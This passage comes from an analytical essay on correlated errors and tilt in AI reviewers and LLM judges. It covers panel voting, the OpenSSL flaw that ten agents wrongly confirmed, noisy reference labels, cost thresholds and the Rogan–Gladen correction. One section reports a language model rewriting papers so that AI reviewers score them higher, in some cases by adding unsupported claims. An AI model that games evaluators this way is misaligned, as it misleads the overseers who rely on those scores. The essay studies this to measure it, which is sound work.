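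Even if reviewers make independent errors, their majority verdict can be unreliable when they share a strong tilt. In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct modules. If three reviewers each rejected correct modules at that rate, with independent errors, their majority would reject 63% of them.

### How strongly models' errors are correlated

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer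 would attract people too.

A majority vote can't recover a right answer that most of the panel misses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average ρ was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

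On one test, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On three other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But Kohli needed the reference labels to identify the best member. A developer without labels might have to pick a member at random, and on the first test the panel was about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member.

Verdicts were still right more often when all nine models agreed (90.9%) than when at least one dissented (63.1%). But if the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, rather than 9.1%.

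Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among newer models. Their judges chose the better of two responses. The table shows the results on 400 pairs.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
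| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding the five small models to the six larger ones doubled the number of effective votes and raised accuracy slightly. This mixed panel was still less accurate than GPT, Claude and Grok alone, probably because the small models were so often wrong. GPT, Claude and Grok did much worse on 300 pairs about safety, where the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3% compared with their 68.0%.

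Some errors that strong models share may be errors in the reference labels. If a label is wrong, every model that judges the item correctly appears to make the same mistake. Only one hardware module made all 12 of Mahmud's reviewers fail, and the cause was a mismatch between its specification and the reference design.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, reports that its panel of 21 judges counted as about 2.6 votes but still outperformed each individual judge.

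### How much AI reviews overlap

Reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so a panel that agrees might still notice a wide range of faults. In their study of 82 papers, Kim and colleagues compared criticisms in pairs, counting two as the same if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with only about 3% of the pairs from two people. GPT-5.4 made the comparisons, and the researchers corrected the totals for its error rates on 164 pairs they had labelled by hand.

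These percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because human reviews were about twice as long and longer lists form many more pairs that don't match. Two AI reviews averaging 4.2 criticisms each form about 18 pairs, and a 21% match rate gives nearly four matches. Two human reviews averaging 8.8 criticisms each form about 77 pairs, and a 3% match rate gives two or three. Relative to review length, the AI reviewers still repeated each other roughly three times as much as people did. The models also had the same prompt, which may have led them to similar points.

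For 83% of the human criticisms, at least one of the three AI reviewers criticised the same part of the paper, but for only 46% did at least one make the same criticism. A single AI reviewer matched 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human reviewer did (26%). If each AI reviewer had matched 27% independently of the others, the three together would have matched about 61% rather than 46%.

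Replacing one of three human reviewers with a model would therefore hardly narrow the range of feedback, but replacing all three would lose over half of the specific criticisms. Authors would also get some new criticisms, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and experts judged 82% of those correct.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Detection software had classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. The researchers converted the reviews into numerical representations and measured how similar reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was slightly higher for AI-generated reviews (0.486) than for the rest (0.467).

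The difference was larger when the researchers generated new reviews of 60 papers. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.646, compared with 0.470 for the human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human reviews of it. The similarity measure reflects style as well as content, but this same-paper difference was larger, relative to the spread in the data, when they compared only the weaknesses and questions.

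The AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The low correlation with human scores is weak evidence against the models, because human reviewers hardly agree with one another either. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) cites correlations of 0.14 to 0.18 between human reviewers at ICLR, and found one of 0.31 for papers on language technology. So the AI reviewers agreed with people about as much as ICLR's human reviewers agreed with one another, but far more with each other.

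The AI reviewers also gave much higher scores than the human reviewers. GPT's average score was 7.3 and Claude's was 6.1, while the human average was 4.3. Averaging the two models gives 6.7, so combining them would still leave a strong tilt towards acceptance.

In the real ICLR data, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. But the organisers based their decisions partly on these reviews, so acceptance isn't an independent measure of quality.

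### More samples, providers and prompts

Sampling one model several times removes only its random errors, not any consistent tilt. Repeated sampling did not help the three models that Mahmud tested this way, because they mostly repeated their mistakes.

Combining models from different providers helps more, though often not by much. A majority vote of three models from different providers matched Mahmud's best single reviewer, at 97.4%, and the best trio, chosen in hindsight, reached 98.2%. Most of the 12 reviewers leaned towards rejection, so a typical panel of them would probably lean the same way.

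Models from different companies don't necessarily make different errors. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a ρ of 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

Changing the prompt seems to reduce shared errors less than changing the model does. Hossain and colleagues gave each small model two kinds of prompt, and on their main dataset errors were as correlated between the two kinds of prompt as within each kind. In another test, Kohli told all nine models to reason step by step, which raised the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

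More complex ways of counting votes have also helped little. Kohli tried weighting the models by their accuracy and estimating their error patterns from the votes. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues tested two rules that discount agreement among judges with similar errors, but neither beat a simple majority vote on any of eight fact-checking datasets.

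### How the voting rule moves the threshold

The number of votes needed to reject an item is the whole panel's threshold. In the table, three reviewers each wrongly reject 20% of sound items and wrongly accept 20% of flawed ones. The last two columns assume, as before, that the reviewers give one shared verdict on 60% of items.

| Rule | False rejection, independent errors | False acceptance, independent errors | False rejection, ρ = 0.6 | False acceptance, ρ = 0.6 |
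|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Any one vote rejects (a veto) | 48.8% | 0.8% | 31.5% | 12.3% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 10.4% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| All three must vote to reject | 0.8% | 48.8% | 12.3% | 31.5% |

A veto reduces false acceptance but raises false rejection, so it suits a panel that is too lenient. Jain and colleagues tried one on their 14 lenient judges of programming feedback, letting four votes reject an item. The panel then accepted 69.1% of the invalid feedback, down from 80.8% under a majority vote, and rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Any item with a majority against it also has at least four votes against it, so the veto can add false rejections but can't remove any.

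Invalid comments were rare, so most of the comments the veto rejected were valid. In 1,000 comments, about 75 would be invalid. The veto would catch about 23 of them, compared with 14 for the majority vote, but it would also reject about 42 valid comments.

This matters less for Jain and colleagues' aim of estimating what share of a model's feedback is valid. The veto rejects about 65 comments, close to the 75 that are actually invalid, because its two kinds of error partly cancel. Its largest error in estimating the share was 2.8%, compared with 4.8% for the majority vote. But the same rule would be a poor way to choose which comments to show students. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number of votes.

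Missing votes can also tilt a panel's verdict. About 10% of the judges' outputs had no usable label, and because the majority rule required eight votes for "valid", each missing label had the same effect as a vote to reject. Repairing most of these outputs cut the majority rule's largest error from 14.8% to 4.8%.

If any one reviewer could veto a module, Mahmud's reviewers would reject even more correct modules, which was already their main fault. Requiring all of them to agree before rejecting a module would reduce these false alarms, but the reviewers would miss more bugs.

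A panel with mixed roles also needs a voting rule. Agarwal had some agents argue that a reported security flaw was real while others tried to refute it, which should push their errors in opposite directions. But in the first stage, either of two refuting agents could reject a report on its own by producing a refutation based on the code. Under this rule, if five agents each wrongly refuted 20% of real flaws, with independent errors, together they would discard 67% of them.

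### The OpenSSL flaw that did not exist

The worst mistake Agarwal's agents shared was about OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They reported that its code for encrypted messages was open to a Bleichenbacher attack. In this attack, the attacker sends many altered versions of an encrypted message and watches how the program responds. If the responses reveal which versions have valid padding (the filler added before encryption), the attacker can gradually recover the secret.

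Agarwal writes in one place that more than 80 agents unanimously confirmed the flaw. In the detailed account, the whole campaign used more than 80 agents, and ten of them, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, were specifically assigned to check the flaw. All ten confirmed it.

The agents all assumed that valid padding meant the program had recovered the real key to the message's contents. That is true only of the original message. An altered version with valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails a later integrity check. An altered version with invalid padding fails the same way, so the attacker can't tell the two apart.

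Another agent, starting with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, which refuted the claim.

Adding agents could hardly have prevented this mistake. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, ten agents count as 1.56 independent votes and 80 count as 1.65. On this question the correlation was effectively complete, because every agent relied on the same false assumption. Telling the agents to refute the claim didn't help either, because it changed their goal without correcting that assumption about the code.

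A model from another family might have questioned the assumption. In a separate project on libfuse, a library for building file systems, one such model found errors in 3 of 19 fixes that agents from a single family had approved. But Agarwal did not run controlled comparisons, so the benefit of using a model from another family is uncertain.

Unanimous verdicts in Kohli's test were right much more often than split ones, so Agarwal's conclusion that unanimity should not by itself raise confidence is too strong as a general rule. But the OpenSSL case is a good reason to run a test whenever one is available, even when all the agents agree.

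The test has to measure the software under review, though. When Agarwal's agents examined wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test program meant to demonstrate a leak detected its own calculation instead, so it appeared to confirm a flaw.

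## Why no reference standard is neutral

Anyone who measures a reviewer's tilt needs a reference standard, such as an expert's judgement, a test result or an official record. Some of the labels these standards provide are wrong, and others reflect a view about which errors matter more or what counts as good work. Once authors know which score they need, they may also find ways to reach it without improving the work.

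### How often experts disagree

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers. Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. According to Hatzel and colleagues, a paper rejected by one committee had roughly a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers. If both had picked that many at random, each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices, so they did agree to some extent about quality.

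Suppose a researcher used one committee's decisions as the reference labels and scored the other committee as if it were a reviewing model. Its false rejection rate would be 50% and its false acceptance rate 15%, giving a d′ of about 1.0 and a c of about −0.5. It would appear to lean towards rejection, but so would the first committee if the roles were swapped, and they can't both be the stricter one. The apparent tilt arises because the labels are noisy and both committees reject most papers. A model could therefore look harsh when scored against human decisions without rejecting more papers than people do.

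Labels for individual criticisms are noisy too. The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but because most of the criticisms were correct, two experts who guessed at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which works better when one answer is much more common, and it was 0.82.

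Of the 908 criticisms that two experts rated, both called 743 correct and about 36 incorrect, and they disagreed about the other 129. When one expert called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 36% of the time. The label "correct" is fairly reliable in this study, but the finding that 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were incorrect depends on the label "incorrect", which is not reliable.

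How well human fact-checkers agree depends on the claims and the rating scale. Professional fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3% of posts in the comparison with Grok-3 that Wack and Warren cite. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker and found little agreement on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, another American fact-checker, and found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims.

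The last result is much better partly because the researchers first adjusted for minor differences between the ratings. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and two organisations that both pick an obvious hoax will probably agree about it. Labels for such claims are more trustworthy than labels for half-true statements by politicians, but testing a model on obvious hoaxes shows less about how it handles difficult cases.

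### When a test gives the wrong label

Labels from simulation can be wrong too, though they seem safer than labels from opinion. Mahmud initially had 120 pairs of hardware modules, but an audit showed that six of the "buggy" modules worked the same way as their correct counterparts. Three contained a short artificial delay, so the test program read their output too early. The other three differed only in how the simulator handled the first moments of the run.

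The 12 models correctly accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 reviews. Under the original labels, all 59 counted as missed bugs, half of the 118 misses in the whole test.

A simple formula shows why so few bad labels did so much damage. Let e be the share of "flawed" items that are really sound, and s the share of those that the reviewer accepts. Then

apparent false acceptance = (1 − e) × true false acceptance + e × s

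In Mahmud's original test, e was 6/120, or 5%, and s was 59/72, or 82%. The models' false acceptance rate on the valid pairs was 4.3%, so the apparent rate was 0.95 × 4.3% + 0.05 × 82%, or 8.2%. Bad labels matter most when reviewers rarely make the error being measured, because mislabeled pairs then account for a larger share of the apparent errors.

Bad labels can also make the better reviewer look worse. On the original test, a perfect reviewer would have had an apparent false acceptance rate of 5%, while one that rejected everything would have had a rate of zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly accepted all six mislabelled modules, which raised its apparent rate from 3.5% to 8.3%. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly rejected three of them, so its rate rose only from zero to 2.5%.

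The faulty labels also made the bugs from one specially trained code-writing model look unusually hard to spot. Most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of them, but all of these apparent misses came from the three modules with delays. Once Mahmud removed those modules, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of that model's bugs.

Some labels may still be wrong. Mahmud inspected the modules that had failed on only a few outputs, but did not formally prove that the other labels were right. A "correct" module could also contain a bug that its test program never triggers. If a reviewer found such a bug and rejected the module, that would count as a false rejection.

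### What a threshold says about costs

Even with perfect labels, an unsure reviewer needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Let p be the probability that an item is flawed, C_FR the cost of a false rejection and C_FA the cost of a false acceptance. Assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. Rejecting the item is a mistake only if it is sound, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is flawed, so the expected cost is p × C_FA. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

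(1 − p) × C_FR < p × C_FA, or p > C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA)

If a missed flaw and a false rejection are equally harmful, the reviewer should reject anything with more than a 50% chance of being flawed. If a missed flaw is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a false rejection is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises to 90%.

Two reviewers can therefore agree that an item has a 30% chance of being flawed and still give opposite verdicts. Someone checking the software in a pacemaker might reject the item, while someone checking a draft for discussion might accept it. They weigh missed flaws against false alarms differently, though neither has misread the evidence. If a researcher scores one reviewer against the other's labels, that difference will show up as an error. This may explain some of the disagreement between the two groups who graded the same trials for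 risk of bias.

Accuracy isn't neutral either, because it counts missed errors and false alarms equally. In Mahmud's test, which reviewer is best depends on how much worse a missed bug is than a false alarm.

| Model | Correct modules rejected, of 114 | Buggy modules accepted, of 114 | Best choice if a missed bug costs this many false alarms (half of modules buggy) | The same, if 5% of modules are buggy |
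|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | Fewer than 2 | Fewer than 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 to 9 | 38 to 171 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | 0 | More than 9 | More than 171 |

(The counts leave out one unusable answer from Claude Haiku 5.5. The boundaries are rough, because they depend on a handful of errors.)

A company that sells cheap toys and one that makes aircraft controls could read the same table and correctly choose different models.

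### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements in their work. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that we would want stronger evidence that a drug's toxic ingredient is below a lethal amount than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

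Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and reported different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. The more borderline cases a pathologist calls tumours, the more dangerous dioxin looks. People who label data for tests of AI reviewers face borderline cases too.

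In the best-known reply, Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A reviewing model could likewise report a 30% chance of a flaw, and a pacemaker manufacturer and someone writing a discussion draft could each apply their own threshold.

I think this reply is right about the last step and gives a good reason to ask a reviewer for probabilities. But the earlier judgements remain. Rudner had already objected that settling on a probability means accepting a claim about how strong the evidence is. Someone also has to define the claim that is being given a probability. Mahmud decided that a module with sound logic and an awkward delay was not buggy, which makes sense for judging the hardware that the code describes. An engineer who needed the module to work in that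 simulation might have decided otherwise.

A model's stated probabilities may also be useless in practice for setting a sensible threshold. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence in its verdict on 224 of Mahmud's 228 modules, but it was wrong about 21% of them.

### Rubrics and disputed ideas of rigour

Developers often give an AI reviewer a rubric that defines what counts as a flaw. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) examined 23 recent papers that link research quality to signs an AI could detect. Hullman accepts AI checks of a paper's integrity, such as whether its citations exist and whether its code reproduces the reported numbers, but objects to rubrics that rank papers by signs of rigour that experts still dispute.

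Replication is one of these signs, but it can mislead. A result seems more credible when other researchers get it again with new data, yet a false result can replicate every time if each study repeats the same fault. For example, a new AI model could keep beating its rivals because the test questions had leaked into its training data. Studies can also fail to replicate a real effect because they are too small to detect it reliably.

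Another sign is robustness, meaning that a result survives changes to the analysis, such as controlling for different variables. Some of the papers propose having AI run many alternative analyses and treating consistent results as more credible. Hullman points out that someone has to choose which analyses to run. If 80% of them support a claim, that doesn't mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true, because the analyses are not a random sample of anything. Adding many weak variations of one analysis would change the percentage without adding evidence.

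Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect data, helps readers tell predictions from explanations that came later. A reviewer whose rubric requires it would mark down exploratory work, including much of the research on AI, where researchers often make progress by building tests and studying errors. Whether that is a fault in the research or the rubric depends on what kind of science a journal wants to encourage.

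The signs can still be useful. Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much a reviewer would gain from knowing that a result was statistically significant or had replicated once. Both facts helped with judging whether an effect was large compared with the noise in the data, but not whether its direction was right. A rubric should therefore state what each sign is meant to help the reviewer judge, and Hullman recommends that developers also state how the sign should affect the decision and when it is likely to mislead.

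Many developers propose leaving the final judgement to people, who can ignore a flag they disagree with. Hullman doubts that this is enough, because a busy reviewer is unlikely to know what a flag means if its developer can't say. Flags also direct people's attention to some faults and away from others.

### Fact-checking aligned with a state

The choice of standard matters even more when a government makes it. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how authoritarian states have adopted the language and methods of fact-checking. Russia sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network. A state-backed project called War on Fakes endorses claims that suit the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. During the pandemic, another Russian project asked the public to report news that contradicted official figures, including death counts.

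A fact-checker's verdict can be accurate and still mislead. Asmolov cites fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime who pointed out that protest images had been altered with AI, then presented the images as evidence that the protests were staged. A test that checked only whether the images were altered would have marked these fact-checkers correct.

Language models can have similar limits. Journalists found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censor topics related to the war in Ukraine, and that China's DeepSeek avoids sensitive questions about Chinese politics. American models have also given distorted answers to political questions in Chinese. Asmolov calls the evidence partial, and it is of little use for judging how far states already use AI to check facts. The head of the Russian news agency TASS has said that the Global Fact-Checking Network uses AI to identify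 false information, but Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent, not proof of a working system.

When developers measure tilt against reference labels, high agreement shows only that the model matches whoever supplied the labels. If the labels come from a state-backed fact-checker, for example, a model that repeats the government's position will score close to 100%.

Asmolov suggests that AI should set out competing interpretations of an event instead of ruling on what is true, and adds that this doesn't make all claims equally valid. The approach suits disputes about what an event means, but is less suited to questions with a recorded answer, such as how many people a hospital admitted on a given day. A government could also abuse it, because someone still has to choose which interpretations the model presents.

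### When authors write for the reviewer

A reviewer's score may start out as a good measure, but it can stop being one when people make it their target. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose that a reviewer's score is the sum of a paper's quality and its style, and that quality has twice the standard deviation of style. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.89. Now suppose that half the authors polish their style to please the reviewer, which raises their scores by two standard deviations of quality. The correlation falls to 0.67, although the quality of the papers hasn't changed. If every author's score rose by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.89, but weaker papers would pass any fixed threshold.

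Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 conference papers in response to AI reviews, without running any new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. Most of the changes were to style, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support, so papers sometimes got worse while their scores rose.

Hatzel and colleagues set stricter limits on the editing and found a modest effect. After ten rounds of surface edits, 36% of papers scored higher and 22% scored lower. But scores also vary between runs, and when the model rescored the unedited papers, 27% went up and 28% went down. No people reviewed the edited versions, and some of the edits reorganised the text, which may have made those papers better.

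The best evidence that such revision can help comes from *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a conference where AI reviewers judged papers by people and by AI. A model then revised the low-scoring papers in line with the reviews. Average scores rose by 0.30 points for the AI-written papers and 0.36 for the human-written ones. People then examined 174 problems that could be fixed by editing the text of the AI-written papers, and found an improvement in 81.

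Some of the rise in scores probably didn't come from the revisions. The researchers revised only papers that had scored badly, and some of those had been unlucky, so a second review would have raised their average even without revisions. Still, AI reviewers and people agreed that the revisions did some good.

AI reviewers and people disagreed about which papers were better. The AI reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones, even though the AI-written papers reported a model's predictions instead of results from real experiments. Li and colleagues showed people the 15 pairs of papers on the same topic with the largest gaps in score. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the AI-written one in 33.3%. The sample is small, but it suggests that an author could gain more from imitating the style that AI reviewers score highly than from doing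 the research.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that AI should not write reviews until tests show that authors can't easily manipulate its scores. Hullman replies that no reviewer will ever pass such a test, because any sign of quality a machine can detect gives authors something to aim at. The same is true of human reviewers, but Baumann and colleagues argue that flattering one person's taste doesn't work on everyone, whereas a single rewriting method raised scores from several models.

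### Why some reviewers are still better than others

Even if every standard has faults, we can still compare reviewers on questions whose answers depend very little on anyone's values. We can test whether a program returns the right date for a given input, or check a court record to see whether a judge signed an order. Proof-checking software can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before, although a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant.

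Imperfect labels can also rank reviewers correctly. Putting the six faulty pairs back into Mahmud's test lowers every model's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.4 points, but the order of the 12 models stays the same except for a tie at the top. The faulty labels badly distorted the false acceptance rates but had almost no effect on the comparison between a model that rejects 2% of correct modules and one that rejects 59%.

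Some comparisons don't depend on the costs of the two errors. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected fewer correct modules than Llama 3.3 70B and also accepted fewer buggy ones, so it was the better reviewer in this test however someone weighs the two errors. This reasoning rules out nine of the 12 models, because for each of them another model did at least as well on both kinds of error and better on at least one. A buyer needs a view about costs only to choose among the remaining three, which are the models in the table of costs.

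## How to estimate and correct a reviewer's tilt

A developer who knows a reviewer's two error rates can correct its totals and decide how much weight to give a single objection. The developer needs to measure those rates on the reviewer's own task, because the same model can be harsh on one task and lenient on another.

### Measuring the two error rates

The developer first collects sound and flawed items of the kind the reviewer will judge. Past cases are a good source if a test, a record or an expert has since settled them. The people who label the items shouldn't see the reviewer's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which may have biased the labels towards it. Wrong labels distort the measured rates, especially when the reviewer makes few mistakes.

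Planting errors in sound work is easier than finding real ones, but it can give a misleading estimate of how much a reviewer misses. Mahmud's reviewers missed about three times as many real bugs as planted ones in the same designs. A planted bug, such as a swapped operator, changes one visible symbol, while a real bug from a code-writing model is part of code that the model wrote to look right. Known real errors aren't a perfect sample either, since they include only those that somebody found.

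The items should contain no clues to the answer or the author. Mahmud removed file names and telltale comments, such as one marking the correct line. Self-review in the original session needs a separate test on drafts the model has just written in that session, because a test on other models' work won't reveal the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found.

The developer should then run the reviewer with the same model version, prompt, tools and output format it will have in use. Even whether the verdict comes before or after the reason can change the error rates, so rates measured with one prompt don't apply to another. The developer should count abstentions separately and note whether each objection was about the real fault.

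Both error rates need confidence intervals. If a reviewer rejects 10 of 100 sound items, the 95% interval for its false rejection rate runs from about 5% to 18%. With 40 of 400 it runs from about 7% to 13%, and with 100 of 1,000 from about 8% to 12%. Even a perfect score needs an interval. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 buggy modules, but the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate still extends to 3.2%. These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for differences between the test items and the reviewer's real work.

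### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same formula works for reviewers. Let π be the true share of flawed items, FR the false rejection rate and FA the false acceptance rate. The reviewer flags the flawed items that it catches and the sound items that it wrongly rejects:

share flagged = π × (1 − FA) + (1 − π) × FR

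Collecting the terms with π gives

share flagged − FR = π × (1 − FA − FR)

and therefore

π = (share flagged − FR) / (1 − FA − FR)

In the earlier example of rare flaws, GPT-5.4 flagged 32.3% of hardware modules, with error rates of 3.5% and 28.9%. The correction gives

(0.323 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.035 − 0.289) = 0.034 / 0.676 = 5%

This is the share of flawed modules assumed in the example. A developer who counted every flagged module as flawed would have overestimated that share more than sixfold.

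The 5% estimate is very uncertain, because the 28.9% false rejection rate comes from only 114 sound modules and the true rate could be between about 21% and 38%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that accounts for chance in both the reviewed and the labelled items. With 1,000 reviewed modules and Mahmud's labels, the interval runs from 0% to 16%. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from estimating the false rejection rate, so reviewing more modules would hardly narrow the interval, but labelling more sound ones would.

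The same paper has a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels:

flawed items / sound items ≈ (share flagged / share passed) × √(FA / FR)

Here the rule gives a ratio of about one flawed item to six sound ones. But the rule assumes that both error rates are low, and false rejections are common here, so the best split would include an even larger share of sound items.

In simulations with 1,000 reviewed items and 200 labelled ones, the corrected intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw verdicts almost never did.

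Sometimes it is better to ignore the reviewer. Mahmud's test used 228 labelled modules. If engineers instead checked 228 modules drawn at random from the new batch, and 5% were flawed, their interval would run from about 2% to 9%. The paper also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than using the same number of labels to correct the judge. GPT-4.1 mini did well enough to be worth using on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. If a judge's two error rates are equal, they must be below about 15% for the correction to give the more precise estimate, even in the most favourable case, where half the items are flawed.

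The correction is still attractive when the labels already exist, because a developer can reuse them for one batch after another.

### When the correction fails

Statisticians call the denominator, 1 − FA − FR, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that flags sound and flawed items equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes 1.1 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 1.5 for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

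The formula can also return impossible values. In *Catching One in Five*, a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and the corrected share was zero or less. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate for a film catalogue rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. Kim and colleagues used the formula to correct their counts of matching criticisms and set any negative result to zero. That keeps the figure possible, but a negative result is a sign that the error rates may be wrong.

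In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies came out above 100%, and for 28 of those, the whole 95% interval was above 100%. Small samples can't easily explain this. Most likely, the judges' measured error rates didn't apply to the items under test.

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of flawed items changes, because it uses separate error rates for sound and flawed items. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the mix, and the corrected estimate stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average. The paper's own method, which is more precise when the mix stays the same, was off by as much as 14 points.

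A change in the error rates can reverse a conclusion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with an interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points.

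The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (a J of 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38), so no single pair of rates fitted both. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

In mathematics the two models were nearly tied, and their difference in J could have been chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded a tie. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. Applying a correction from one field to another calls for the same caution.

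### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Jain and colleagues extended the correction to their panel of 14 models, which judged one another's programming feedback. They assumed that every writer has a true share of valid feedback and that every judge has two error rates, which stay the same whoever wrote the feedback. This gives 42 unknowns to estimate from 196 observed shares, one for each pair of writer and judge. They searched for the values that best reproduce those shares, with a penalty for departing from what human labels show.

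Without any human labels, the largest error in a writer's estimated share was 15.8 points, because good writers and lenient judges produce similar patterns of approvals. With one writer's feedback labelled, the method matched the best veto rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With five writers labelled, the largest error fell to 1.2 points.

The regression's average error of 1.2 points is only about one point better than a simple guess. Guessing that each writer matched the average of the other five would have missed by 2.3 points on average, and four of the six writers had nearly the same true share, between 92.8% and 93.5%. Only those six writers had labels, so calibrating on five left one to test. The 1.2 is the average of the six errors this produced, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six.

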